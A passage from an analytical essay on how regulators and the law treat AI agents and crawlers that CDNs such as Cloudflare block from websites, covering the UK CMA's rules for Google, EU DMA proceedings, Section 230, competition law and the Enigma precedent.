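Regulators have also intervened on the side of websites. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct on the company. In January 2026 the CMA consulted on a rule that would let publishers stay in ordinary search while keeping their pages out of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results, and out of the training of other Google models.

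Cloudflare wanted the CMA to go beyond an opt-out and make Google use separate crawlers. A site or its CDN can block a separate crawler itself, whereas an opt-out depends on Google keeping its word. Cloudflare's own September arrangement with Google, Apple and Microsoft also depends on this, but a CMA rule would at least carry the threat of a fine.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' work for AI on unfair terms. In January 2026 it began two proceedings under the DMA to specify Google's obligations to its rivals. One concerns whether other companies' assistants get equal access to the Android features that Google's own assistant, Gemini, can use. The other concerns search data, including whether AI chatbot providers are entitled to it. The Android proceeding matters most for agents, since an assistant that can't open apps or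 respond to a spoken command is of limited use on a phone, even if websites allow it in.

### When a CDN blocks for a site

Amazon and Meta were controlling access to their own services, and none of these rulings concerns a CDN that refuses visitors on behalf of someone else. The difference matters first for Section 230. The immunity that ended most of the mail cases covers spam filters because they restrict access to messages their providers consider objectionable. It would be hard to apply to a CDN that refuses an agent, because the CDN restricts access to a shop's own pages, to which nobody objects.

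If the owner of shop.example has chosen to block agents through a CDN such as Cloudflare, the decision is the owner's, and American and European law both leave most shops free to choose how they sell. The agent's operator could hardly blame Cloudflare for carrying out the owner's instruction. The position is less clear if the owner never touched the settings and Cloudflare's default blocked the agent. Cloudflare can reply that owners accepted the default when they signed up and can change it in a minute.

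A competition authority would have to follow the same steps as in the WhatsApp case. It would first define a market, perhaps the filtering of bots for websites, and show that Cloudflare dominates it. Cloudflare's large share of protected sites makes dominance arguable but not certain, since Akamai is strong among the most popular sites. The authority would then have to show conduct that harms rivals. A default that treats every company's agents alike, including Cloudflare's own, would be hard to challenge. A rule that exempted Cloudflare's remote browser or its commercial partners would be much easier to challenge, as would a new charge for access that used to be free.

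In the United States, the nearest precedent is *Enigma*. Cloudflare publishes ratings of other companies' bots, and it sells a remote browser that competes with some of those companies. An operator that lost its Verified status could argue that a rival had falsely labelled its product, much as Enigma did when its software was called a "threat". The operator would have to show that the label was untrue, which in a case like Perplexity's would depend on whose software sent the disguised requests. If the suit survived a motion to dismiss, the operator could demand Cloudflare's logs and its fingerprinting method, and Cloudflare could demand the operator's logs.
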